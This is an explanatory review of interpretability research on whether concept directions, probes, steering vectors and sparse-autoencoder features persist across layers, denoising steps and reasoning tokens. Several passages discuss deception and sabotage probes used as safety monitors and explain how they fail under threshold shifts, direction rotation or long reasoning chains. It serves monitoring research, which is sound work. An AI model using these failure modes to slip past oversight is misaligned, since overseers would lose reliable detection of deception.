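# Do learned concepts remain the same feature across a model's layers, denoising steps and reasoning tokens?

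## Concepts as directions, and three kinds of computation step

A neural network computes its output in stages. A language model passes text through dozens of layers, an image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and a reasoning model writes thousands of words of working before it answers. At every stage the network holds an intermediate result, a long vector of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for concepts in those vectors, such as that a sentence is in French, that a picture will contain a dog, or that an answer is a lie. Most of their tools work on one stage at a time. A tool fitted at one layer, denoising step or token may fail at another if the network represents the concept differently there.

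### Activations and the residual stream

The vector that a network holds at a given stage is its activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, text first becomes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token gets a starting vector, its embedding. Every layer then adds to that vector twice. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out normalisation, as

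$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Applying this rule from the first layer upwards gives a plain sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right).$$

This running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself; each layer reads from it through a linear projection and writes to it by addition. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads delete information by reading it and writing out its negative. This is plausible because the stream has limited room for what the layers write to it. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier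 layers contain about 100 times as many MLP neurons as the stream has dimensions.

In theory, no single coordinate of the residual stream should have a particular meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some coordinates are special in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training. Researchers still usually look for a concept in a direction that spans many coordinates.

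### Concept directions, probes and steering

A feature is whatever in the network represents a concept. Barez and colleagues say that a feature's activation should predict the concept and that the feature should causally affect what the model does. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a feature is also a direction $\phi$ in activation space, so the projection $\phi^\top h(x)$ roughly measures how strongly the concept is present in input $x$. The hypothesis seems to hold for some concepts but not others. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation and list counterexamples, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces.

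The simplest way to find a concept direction is to subtract one average from another. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, takes pairs of matched sentences, one that expresses the concept and one that does not, and records the residual stream at the last token of each. With $\bar h_+^{(\ell)}$ and $\bar h_-^{(\ell)}$ for the two averages at layer $\ell$, the difference-in-means direction is

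$$u^{(\ell)} = \frac{\bar h_+^{(\ell)} - \bar h_-^{(\ell)}}{\left\|\bar h_+^{(\ell)} - \bar h_-^{(\ell)}\right\|}.$$

Henry repeats the calculation independently at every layer, so a 40-layer model yields 40 directions for one concept. How closely they agree has to be measured.

A linear probe is a classifier trained to read the concept from the activation. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect sabotage and deception by language models, computes the score

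$$s_\ell(x) = \frac{w_\ell^\top h_\ell(x)}{\kappa_\ell} + b_\ell,$$

where $w_\ell$ is the learned direction, $b_\ell$ a learned offset, and $\kappa_\ell$ a fixed scale taken from the typical length of activations at that layer. Training chooses $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average of $\log(1 + e^{-y\,s_\ell(x)})$ over labelled transcripts, with $y = 1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, which pushes the two classes to opposite sides of zero. The model itself stays frozen. *Telling FIBS* fits six such probes, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, each independently of the rest. Add a threshold above which the system raises a flag, and the probe becomes a monitor. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe monitors of this kind that look for requests to help with cyberattacks; their findings informed the probes that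 Google DeepMind now runs on user-facing versions of its Gemini model.

A probe's direction can differ from the difference in means. The difference in means joins the centres of two groups of points and ignores how the points are spread around them, whereas a probe uses whatever combination of coordinates best separates the training examples. There may also be many usable directions. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to tell deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models, and the best exceeded 90% accuracy. It then used iterative null space projection, which deletes the direction a probe has found, fits a new probe on what remains, and repeats. This found about 20 directions that encode deception in one 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. With that many available, two probes fitted at neighbouring layers could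 find different directions even if the network's own representation had barely changed.

A good probe shows that the information is present, which is weaker than showing that the model uses it. Steering tests the second point by changing the activation and watching the behaviour. *Persona vectors*, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as differences in means for a personality trait, serve for both reading and steering. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) the researchers project the layer-20 activation onto such a vector $v$ to measure the trait, then add a multiple of it while the model is generating:

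$$h_{20} \leftarrow h_{20} + \beta v.$$

A positive $\beta$ pushes towards the trait and a negative one pushes away from it. The outcome is a choice, such as how many dollars the model shares in the Dictator Game, where one player decides how to divide a sum. Researchers can also remove a concept by subtracting the activation's component along the concept's unit direction $u$, $h \leftarrow h - (u^\top h)\,u$.

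### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and differences in means need labelled examples of a concept that somebody has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into $F$ strengths, most of them zero:

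$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_{i,\cdot}\cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\hat x = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\,W^{dec}_{\cdot,i}.$$

Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W^{dec}_{\cdot,i}\|$, that discourages using many entries at once. The penalty includes the length of each decoder column because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column to compensate, without making the autoencoder any sparser.

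Each entry $i$ is a latent, and the decoder columns together form the dictionary. Each latent has a row of encoder weights that detects it, much as a probe would, and a decoder column that is its direction. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One latent responded to both mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionary may miss some concepts.

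Such a dictionary is specific to the stage it was trained on. A second SAE, trained at another layer, learns its own latents in its own order, so latent 500 in one need not correspond to latent 500 in the other. Crosscoders avoid this problem by training one shared set of latents on several layers at once.

### Layers

Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, but all of them write to the same residual stream. A direction found at layer 10 is therefore a vector in the same space as one found at layer 30, and anyone can compute the angle between them. The two may still differ, and the sum above shows exactly how. Let $\Delta_\ell$ be the difference in means at layer $\ell$ before normalising its length, and let $\delta_j$ be the difference between the average outputs of layer $j$ on sentences with and without the concept. Since averaging is linear,

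$$\Delta_{30} = \Delta_{10} + \delta_{11} + \delta_{12} + \dots + \delta_{30}.$$

The direction stays the same if the twenty layers in between write nothing that distinguishes the two groups of sentences, or if what they write lines up with $\Delta_{10}$. Otherwise, the direction changes. For instance, layer 15 might detect the concept along the old direction and write a more processed version along a new one, while layer 22 deletes the original. The direction changes between layers because the layers have different weights.

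*One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) describes a looped model as one that applies a shared block of layers repeatedly to refine a hidden state. The weights are therefore the same on every pass, and only the incoming state differs.

### Denoising steps

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out, training takes a clean image $x_0$, picks a timestep $t$ between 1 and $T$, and mixes the image with random noise $\epsilon$:

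$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first timestep to almost 0 at the last, where practically nothing of the image is left. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the noise. To generate a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards, from $t=T$ to $t=1$:

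$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the factor for a single step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to $t$. Each step subtracts a scaled amount of the predicted noise and, except at the end, adds a little fresh noise $z$ of size $\sigma_t$. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) used 50 steps to sample from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) covers newer methods that need only a few steps, or one.

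Each denoising step is a complete pass through the network, so specifying an activation requires both a layer and a timestep. The weights are the same at every step, but the input changes from almost pure noise near the start to an almost finished image near the end. In a text-to-image model, the word "dog" in the prompt is available throughout, while the image shows a dog only in later steps. The network might well represent "there should be a dog here" differently from "this is a dog".

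The timestep is a second source of change. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gives the equations for a common design, in which a small network inside each block uses the timestep and the prompt to compute a scale and a shift for the block's normalised input and a gate on its output. All three act channel by channel. If the gate doubles one coordinate and leaves another alone, an output along $(1, 1)$ enters the stream along $(2, 1)$. The same weights can therefore add outputs to the stream in different directions at different timesteps.

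The explicit timestep may matter less than the equations suggest. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, removed the noise level from the inputs of a range of models and found that most got only somewhat worse, while a few improved. *On the Redundancy of Timestep Embeddings in Diffusion Models* (2026) makes a similar argument from theory and experiment. Presumably a model can estimate the noise level from the noisy image itself. If so, removing the timestep would not make the activations alike across steps, because the input distribution would still change.

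### Tokens

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, appending each token to the text before computing the next. The token at position 5,000 passes through the same layer-20 weights as the token at position 5, but its context is different. Elhage and colleagues describe attention heads as moving information from the residual stream of one token to that of another. For the token at position $t$, a head assigns attention weights that sum to one across that position and all earlier ones, then writes the weighted mix of their information into the stream at $t$. The activation on the word "yes" therefore depends on everything that came before it.

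After 5,000 tokens of reasoning, most of the context is the model's own writing, which may be very unlike the short texts used to fit a probe. The concept could also be represented at only a few token positions. For example, a model that has settled on a misleading answer might represent that choice at the tokens where it made it and retrieve it through attention when needed. A probe applied to the tokens in between would then find little.

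Continuous-thought models, such as the one in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), feed the last hidden state back in as the next input instead of a token, so the shared weights must also process vectors that don't correspond to any token.

### A deception probe at another stage

Suppose an engineer fits a deception probe at layer 20 on short answers. Honest answers score around $-2$, deceptive ones score around $+2$, and the threshold is zero. The engineer then runs the same probe at layer 30. By the sum for the residual stream, and ignoring any rescaling between layers, each score changes by exactly $w^\top$ times whatever layers 21 to 30 have written. If that adds 5 to every score, the probe still ranks deceptive answers above honest ones but flags every answer as deceptive. If it adds 4 to the honest scores and nothing to the deceptive ones,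 the two groups become indistinguishable along $w$, although another direction at layer 30 may still separate them.

Keeping the probe at layer 20 but running it 5,000 tokens into a reasoning chain raises other problems. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts fail to generalise to long ones. Their probes were trained to detect cyberattack requests in users' input, so the result applies to deception in a model's own reasoning only by analogy. The probes failed partly because a standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens. If 50 tokens score $+4$ and another 50 score $-1$, the average is $+1.5$, but if 4,950 others score $-1$, it falls to $-0.95$. The monitor then misses the case, even though the direction is as good as before. Kramár and colleagues had better results with probes that use the highest-scoring token instead of the average. They estimated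 that training on long prompts directly would give similar results but raise training costs more than tenfold.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) fitted a probe at a single token, just before a model gives its verdict in a task about recognising deception, and tested whether the same direction was active while the model generated a deceptive response. The test was inconclusive. A few components dominated the averaged activations during generation, and the largest of these tracked response length. On one of the two models, changing the prompt while keeping the label fixed moved the probe as far as changing the label did.

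If the engineer has labelled examples from the new stage, they could fit a new probe there. That may well restore the accuracy, but it would not show whether the new probe reads the old feature or a different one that separates the same examples.

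## What it means for two stages to hold the same feature

Researchers have four common ways to decide whether a feature at one stage is the same as a feature at another:

- Same direction: the two concept directions have a high cosine similarity, $u^\top v/(\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.
- Same activity: the feature is strong on the same inputs at both stages.
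- Same readout: a probe fitted at one stage also works at the other.
- Same effect: an intervention has the same effect at both stages.

A feature can meet some of these criteria and fail the rest, as a small calculation shows.

### A turned direction and a shifted threshold

Suppose half of the activations contain a concept and centre on $+1$ along some direction $u$, while the other half lack it and centre on $-1$. Both halves have Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. A probe that thresholds the position along $u$ at zero classifies $\Phi(1) \approx 84\%$ of the inputs correctly, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

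Suppose the whole activation now rotates between this stage and a later one, so that the concept direction turns to $v$, whose cosine with $u$ is 0.285 (a value from real measurements across layers). The old probe's outputs for the two classes are now centered at $\pm 0.285$, with as much noise as before, so its accuracy falls to $\Phi(0.285) \approx 61\%$. A new threshold doesn't help, because zero is still midway between the classes. Yet every input has the same value along $v$ as it had along $u$ before the rotation, so the feature passes the test of activity. A cosine of 0.285 is also far above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.05.

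Alternatively, the direction stays at $u$ and both class means shift by $+2$, to $+3$ and $+1$. The cosine is then 1, but the old probe flags most inputs as having the concept. It is right on 99.9% of the inputs with the concept and 16% of those without, for an average accuracy of 58%. Moving the threshold to $+2$ restores accuracy to 84%.

| Change between stages | Cosine of old and new direction | Old probe, old threshold | Old probe, new threshold | New probe |
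|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Direction turns | 0.285 | 61% | 61% | 84% |
| Both classes shift by $+2$ | 1 | 58% | 84% | 84% |

The shift lowers accuracy more than the turn does, but it is much easier to repair. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which does not depend on the threshold, distinguishes the two cases. It is the probability that a random input with the concept scores higher than a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance. In this example, AUROC starts at 0.92, stays there after the shift, and falls to 0.66 after the turn.

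Interventions follow a different pattern. After the turn, adding $u$ moves an activation only 0.285 units along $v$. Matching the old effect takes a vector about 3.5 times as long, most of which moves the activation in unrelated directions. After the shift, adding $u$ works as before, but removing the concept by subtracting the component along $u$ does not. The subtraction sets every activation's component along $u$ to zero, which used to be midway between the classes but is now one unit below the average for inputs without the concept.

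Failures caused almost entirely by the threshold do happen in practice. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept a harmful-prompt monitor and its threshold fixed while they replaced the underlying language model with an updated version. They had set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst of 18 comparisons, that rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase. Shire and Kim also cite Varshney's finding, on constructed scores, that a new threshold recovers most of the accuracy lost to a shift but only a minority of what is lost when the signal itself weakens. A turned direction weakens the signal in this sense. The arithmetic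 is the same whether a shift comes from a model update or from a change of stage within one model, and scores could also drift during a conversation.

Even with a refitted threshold, a probe can be barely more accurate than a constant answer. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The carried-over probe did badly on new data where only 13% to 29% of cases were "ready", and the paper concludes that "the failure is a threshold, not a direction". Refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the gap to the best possible threshold, but even the best possible threshold beat a constant answer of "not ready" by less than three percentage points. The probe retained some information, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.76, which is useful for ranking moments in a video but hardly helps to classify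 them.

### How probes and steering directions move

The turn and the shift are both special cases of a linear map with an offset,

$$h' = Ah + b.$$

In the first case $A$ is a rotation, and in the second $A$ is the identity and $b = 2u$. For a general invertible $A$, steering directions and probes change differently.

A steering direction is a difference between two activations. If $h_1 - h_2 = v$, then $h'_1 - h'_2 = Av$, because the offset cancels. A probe has to keep giving each input the same score. Substituting $h = A^{-1}(h' - b)$ into the score gives

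$$w^\top h + c = (A^{-\top}w)^\top h' + \left(c - (A^{-\top}w)^\top b\right),$$

so the probe becomes $w' = A^{-\top}w$, the inverse transpose of $A$ times $w$, and the offset $b$ affects only its threshold. The two rules agree for every vector only if $A = A^{-\top}$, or $A^\top A = I$, which means that $A$ is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. If $A$ also rescales everything by one common factor, they still agree on direction but no longer on length.

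Take $A = \mathrm{diag}(2, \tfrac12)$, which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and start with $v = w = (1,1)$. The steering direction becomes $(2, \tfrac12)$ and the probe becomes $(\tfrac12, 2)$. Two vectors that were identical now have a cosine of

$$\frac{2\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot 2}{4 + \tfrac14} = \frac{2}{4.25} \approx 0.47,$$

even though the moved probe gives every input exactly the score it had before.

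Each vector works less well at the other's job. Suppose the two class centres lie one unit either side of the origin along $(1,1)$, with unit noise, and we apply $A$. The moved probe, $(\tfrac12, 2)$, still classifies 84% of points correctly. The old probe, $(1,1)$, gets 80%, and the new difference in means, $(2,\tfrac12)$, gets 77% as a probe. The map stretches the noise in the first coordinate along with the signal, so a good detector gives that coordinate less weight, while the difference in means gives it more. The moved probe is also a poor steering vector. Adding $(\tfrac12, 2)$ at the new stage corresponds to adding $(\tfrac14, 4)$ at the old one, which pushes almost entirely along the second coordinate.

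Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, complain that researchers treat probes and steering vectors as the same kind of object because a computer stores both as a list of $d$ numbers. They prove that no rule for turning probes into steering directions stays consistent under every invertible linear map. Such a rule needs an inner product, a choice of how to measure lengths and angles. Park and colleagues proposed a "causal inner product" that ties measuring a concept to intervening on it. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this theory covers only a model's last layer, so it gives no way to compare intermediate stages.

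### Testing the two laws between models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the laws on directions transferred from one language model to another. They used instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer just under halfway through each model, and looked mainly at truthfulness and sentiment.

They began within each model, with a family of directions that runs from a probe to the difference in means:

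$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means and $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary among inputs of the same class. A very large $\lambda$ gives the difference in means, and a smaller one corrects more for the noise. In the example above, $(2,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,2)$ are the two ends of this family. Sadeghi and Becker measured detection by AUROC. For steering, they measured how far a push moved the model towards true answers or positive words, at a fixed side effect on unrelated text.

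The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Directions closer to the difference in means steered best, for both concepts in all three models. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in means, but for sentiment the two steered about equally well. In Gemma, the difference in means barely detected truthfulness (AUROC 0.596) but still steered it.

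To carry directions between models A and B, they fitted one linear map with an offset from A to B and another from B to A, using 12,800 pieces of ordinary text without concept labels. A steering direction $\delta$ in A becomes $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$ in B, and a probe $w$ becomes $M_{B\to A}^\top w$. The probe formula uses the reverse map in place of an inverse because a map between spaces of different sizes has no inverse.

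Across twelve combinations of source, target and concept, carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Carried differences in means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own, which was a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 combinations. AUROC has a ceiling, though, and on a scale without one the probes kept 65% to 79% and led in only nine combinations. The maps also fitted the concept texts much worse than ordinary text ($R^2$, the share of variance explained, was 0.13 to 0.47 against 0.48 to 0.70), so some of the steering loss may come from the maps. By the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance, nine of the twelve results were inconclusive, and the twelve are not independent because they come from only three models.

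The evidence that each kind of vector needs its own law is stronger, at least where Gemma is involved. Probes transferred into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of their performance under the probe law, but between $-10\%$ and 17% under the steering law. Gemma's difference in means steered the other two models at 62% to 81% of full strength under the steering law, but between $-13\%$ and 7% under the probe law. Using the wrong law between LLaMA and Qwen usually did much less harm. A pure rotation, for which the two laws are the same, transferred probes about as well as the fitted maps in ten of the twelve cases, so it may often be good enough for reading a concept. Sadeghi and Becker did not try steering with it.

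Sentiment steering also transferred between models when the directions did not align. Directions carried into Gemma from the other two models had cosines of $-0.17$ and $-0.02$ with Gemma's own difference-in-means direction, but steered 72% and 70% as strongly as it did.

### From models to stages

Sadeghi and Becker state these laws for maps between models, and applying them between two stages of one model extends their work. The algebra is the same wherever $h$ and $h'$ come from, but fitting $A$ requires paired activations. For layers, we can pair activations from the same token at both layers, and for denoising steps, from the same image at two noise levels. Pairing is harder across token positions, because no activation at token 5 obviously corresponds to a given one at token 5,000.

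In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) fitted maps of this form between layers of one language model. They measured how well the mapped activation predicted the later layer's activation along SAE decoder directions. Maps into layer 10 from one or four layers earlier recovered many features almost perfectly, with $R^2$ above 0.95, and maps from further back recovered fewer. For layer 21, however, the average fit was worst from ten layers back and improved at longer distances, which they do not explain.

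When the fit is good, reading a direction $d$ at the later layer gives nearly the same result as reading $A^\top d$ at the earlier one, so the earlier layer already contained the information in linear form. This doesn't establish that the two layers hold the same feature, because the method cannot distinguish a feature that the layers passed along from one that they combined linearly from several earlier features.

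### Matching directions, descriptions and effects

A feature could keep its direction across layers while its meaning changed. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tests for this by comparing automatically generated descriptions of matched SAE latents. The average description similarity was 0.682 for the pairs that matched best in direction and 0.157 for those that matched worst. This is some evidence that latents with similar directions have similar meanings, but the best-matched pairs were overwhelmingly latents for a single name, such as "Cruz" or "Matt", in the adjacent layers 5 and 6. Features that recognise one token are probably the easiest kind to preserve.

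Matching descriptions are weak evidence of matching activity. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists three latents from layers 6, 19 and 29 of Llama 3.1 that share the description "references to coffee". On the same text about coffee, the three had different activation patterns.

The same effect can also come from different directions within a single layer. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use the matrix $J$ that maps a small change in the activation to a change in the model's output scores. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, so adding $v_0$ to a steering vector $v$ makes no difference to first order. Behaviour alone then can't identify a unique vector. They tested this on five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, and compared two steering vectors for each trait, the difference in means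 and the direction of greatest variance. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from $-0.54$ to $+0.32$, yet the trait scores they produced never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The argument has a gap because $J$ depends on the prompt, so a $v_0$ that does nothing on one prompt may do something on another. The experiment is also hard to interpret because it compares the two vectors with each other, and they would appear equally effective if neither had much effect. Still, if several steering vectors at one layer can have the same effect, a low cosine between layers is weak evidence that the representation changed, as it is for the many deception probes that Boxo and colleagues found.

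In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about features on a six-level scale. They treat recovering a feature's direction as a separate claim from reading its value or changing behaviour through it, and say it needs its own evidence.

### A fact about the network or a choice of description

Whether two stages meet each of the four criteria is a factual question once the model, the stages, the data and a tolerance for error are specified. Which criterion defines "same feature" is a choice that should depend on the purpose. An engineer who wants to reuse a monitor needs the readout to transfer, including its threshold, and can ignore the cosine similarity between the two stages' directions. Someone who wants to explain what the layers do may care a great deal that the direction changed.

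Yao and colleagues treat the choice as one of which differences between representations to ignore. If two representations count as the same whenever a rotation and a shift connect them, cosines and lengths are both meaningful. If representations that differ in overall scale also count as the same, cosines are still meaningful, but lengths, and therefore steering strengths, are not. If any invertible linear map can connect them, neither cosines nor lengths are meaningful, and only properties such as the number of dimensions a set of directions spans still are.

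The architecture limits which similarity measures are meaningful. An attention head compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from others. In the standard design, multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every attention score unchanged. This can change the cosine between two keys, so that cosine isn't determined by what the model computes. The residual stream doesn't have this problem, because a rotation applies to every layer alike and leaves all cosines unchanged, even those between layers.

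Yao and colleagues also object to using a direction from one layer unchanged in another merely because both layers have the same number of coordinates. There is a better reason to do this in the residual stream, since all layers write to the same vector, but that reason applies only to information that the layers in between do not change.

The more maps we allow between two stages, the easier it is to find the same feature in both, and eventually it becomes trivial. Yao and colleagues cite Kornblith and colleagues' result that, when activations have at least as many dimensions as there are sampled inputs, a similarity measure unaffected by any invertible linear map generally cannot distinguish two representations. Any fitted map therefore needs to be tested on inputs that weren't used to fit it. Fitting the map without concept labels, as Sadeghi and Becker did, also prevents it from simply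 learning the concept.

Whether two stages hold the same feature depends as much on how the concept is described as on the geometry. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples is a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, which Nanda and colleagues studied. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were right 62% to 75% of the time. Probes for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Since the players alternate, "mine" means black at one move and white at the next. A researcher who looked for "black" in this network would therefore see a feature that reverses at almost every token, even though the feature for "mine" never changes.

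Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also have this problem, even though no human chooses their concepts in advance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) show that the concepts an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. They compared SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. The larger dictionaries contained some latents that the smaller ones missed, and others that split or combined the smaller ones' latents. One latent for "Einstein" decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

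SAEs combine concepts into single latents because training rewards using few latents at once. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can learn six latents and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn all nine pairs and use one. If the SAE at layer 10 has "blue" and "square" while the SAE at layer 20 has "blue square", matching latents one by one finds only partial agreement, even if the network represents colour and shape identically at both layers. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and equally strong, the cosine between "blue square" and either one is 0.71. Leask and colleagues used a cosine cutoff to separate new latents from familiar ones, and after exploring the data they set it at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. They recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

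## Concept directions measured separately at each layer

The most direct way to check whether a concept keeps its direction is to estimate the direction separately at each layer and compare the results. Henry did this for 17 concepts in 29 base models (models not yet trained to be chat assistants) with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The concepts include negation, sentiment, urgency and deception, and each has about 250 matched pairs of paragraphs. Fourteen language models wrote the pairs. The figures below are from the paper's second version (August 2026), which corrects the first and withdraws several of its claims.

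### How far the direction turns

Henry first measures how well each layer separates the two classes of text:

$$S(\ell) = \frac{\left\|\bar h_+^{(\ell)} - \bar h_-^{(\ell)}\right\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_+^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_-^{(\ell)}\right)}}.$$

The numerator is the distance between the class averages. The denominator is the typical spread within a class, since $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ sums the variance over all coordinates. The curve of this separation score against depth has one or more peaks. Henry cuts the curve at the low point between neighbouring peaks and calls each piece a Concept Allocation Zone. The zones cover the whole network, and the average model has 2.21 zones per concept. A Geometric Evolution Map records the difference-in-means direction at each layer of one zone.

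The main result is that the cosine between a concept's direction at a zone's first layer and its direction at the zone's last layer averages 0.285 across the 493 combinations of concept and model. The cosine is below 0.5 in 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%. The average is low in every model, from 0.103 in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.489 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Estimation error alone would also lower the cosine. To measure it, Henry split each concept's pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models from several families, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970. This baseline is somewhat high because it comes from the layer where separation peaks and the estimate is most precise. The noise is probably greater at a zone's first layer, but it is unlikely to account for most of the gap between 0.970 and 0.285. Gemma-2-2B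 is an exception, since its two estimates had a cosine of only 0.760. A fitted curve suggests that it would need about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable estimate, so its results are weak evidence about how Gemma represents concepts.

The figure of 0.285 also depends on where the zones begin and end. If every layer turns the direction by an angle with cosine $c$, each time towards a new dimension, the cosine after $k$ layers is $c^k$, so longer zones have lower cosines. The measured cosines follow this pattern, with a correlation of $-0.53$ between a zone's cosine and the number of layers it spans. Different settings for finding zones would therefore change the average even if the models stayed the same. The largest turn in a single layer hardly depends on a zone's length. It averages 0.380 on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is a right angle, which corresponds to a cosine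 of 0.62 between two neighbouring layers.

The network may keep the original direction even when the cosine is low. Suppose the layers in a zone leave the original difference between the classes unchanged and add a perpendicular one 3.4 times as long. The cosine between the original difference and the combined one is then $1/\sqrt{1+3.4^2} \approx 0.28$. A probe fitted at the start of the zone might still work at the end, depending on how much noise the layers have added along its direction.

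Henry's comparison can also understate change, because it takes the absolute value of every cosine and so counts a complete reversal as no change. A probe carried across such a reversal would give the opposite predictions.

### After a zone ends

The direction changes less just after a zone than inside it. Henry compares the direction at the last layer of each zone, the "settled direction", with the direction at the next layer, the "handoff layer". Of the 1,091 zones, 493 end at the model's final layer, so their settled direction is compared with itself. For the other 598, the mean cosine is 0.828, and about half exceed 0.85. Inside zones, the average rotation per layer is 0.295, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.70.

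However, 0.828 is still well below the noise baseline, and it covers only one step, which leads straight into the next zone because the zones have no gaps between them. If the direction kept turning at this slower rate for seven layers, always towards new dimensions, the cosine would fall to $0.828^7 \approx 0.27$, about the same as across a whole zone. In the first version of the study, Henry claimed that the direction stays stable through the remaining depth, but has since withdrawn the claim because neither version compares the settled direction with the one at the output.

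### Is the settled direction a better probe?

If directions turn inside a zone and then settle, the end of the zone might be the best place to take a probe from. Henry tested this by ablation, which removes the concept direction from each activation. One arm ablated the settled direction at every zone's handoff layer, and the other ablated the local direction at every zone's separation peak. The arm that left less separation between the classes at the model's final layer counted as better.

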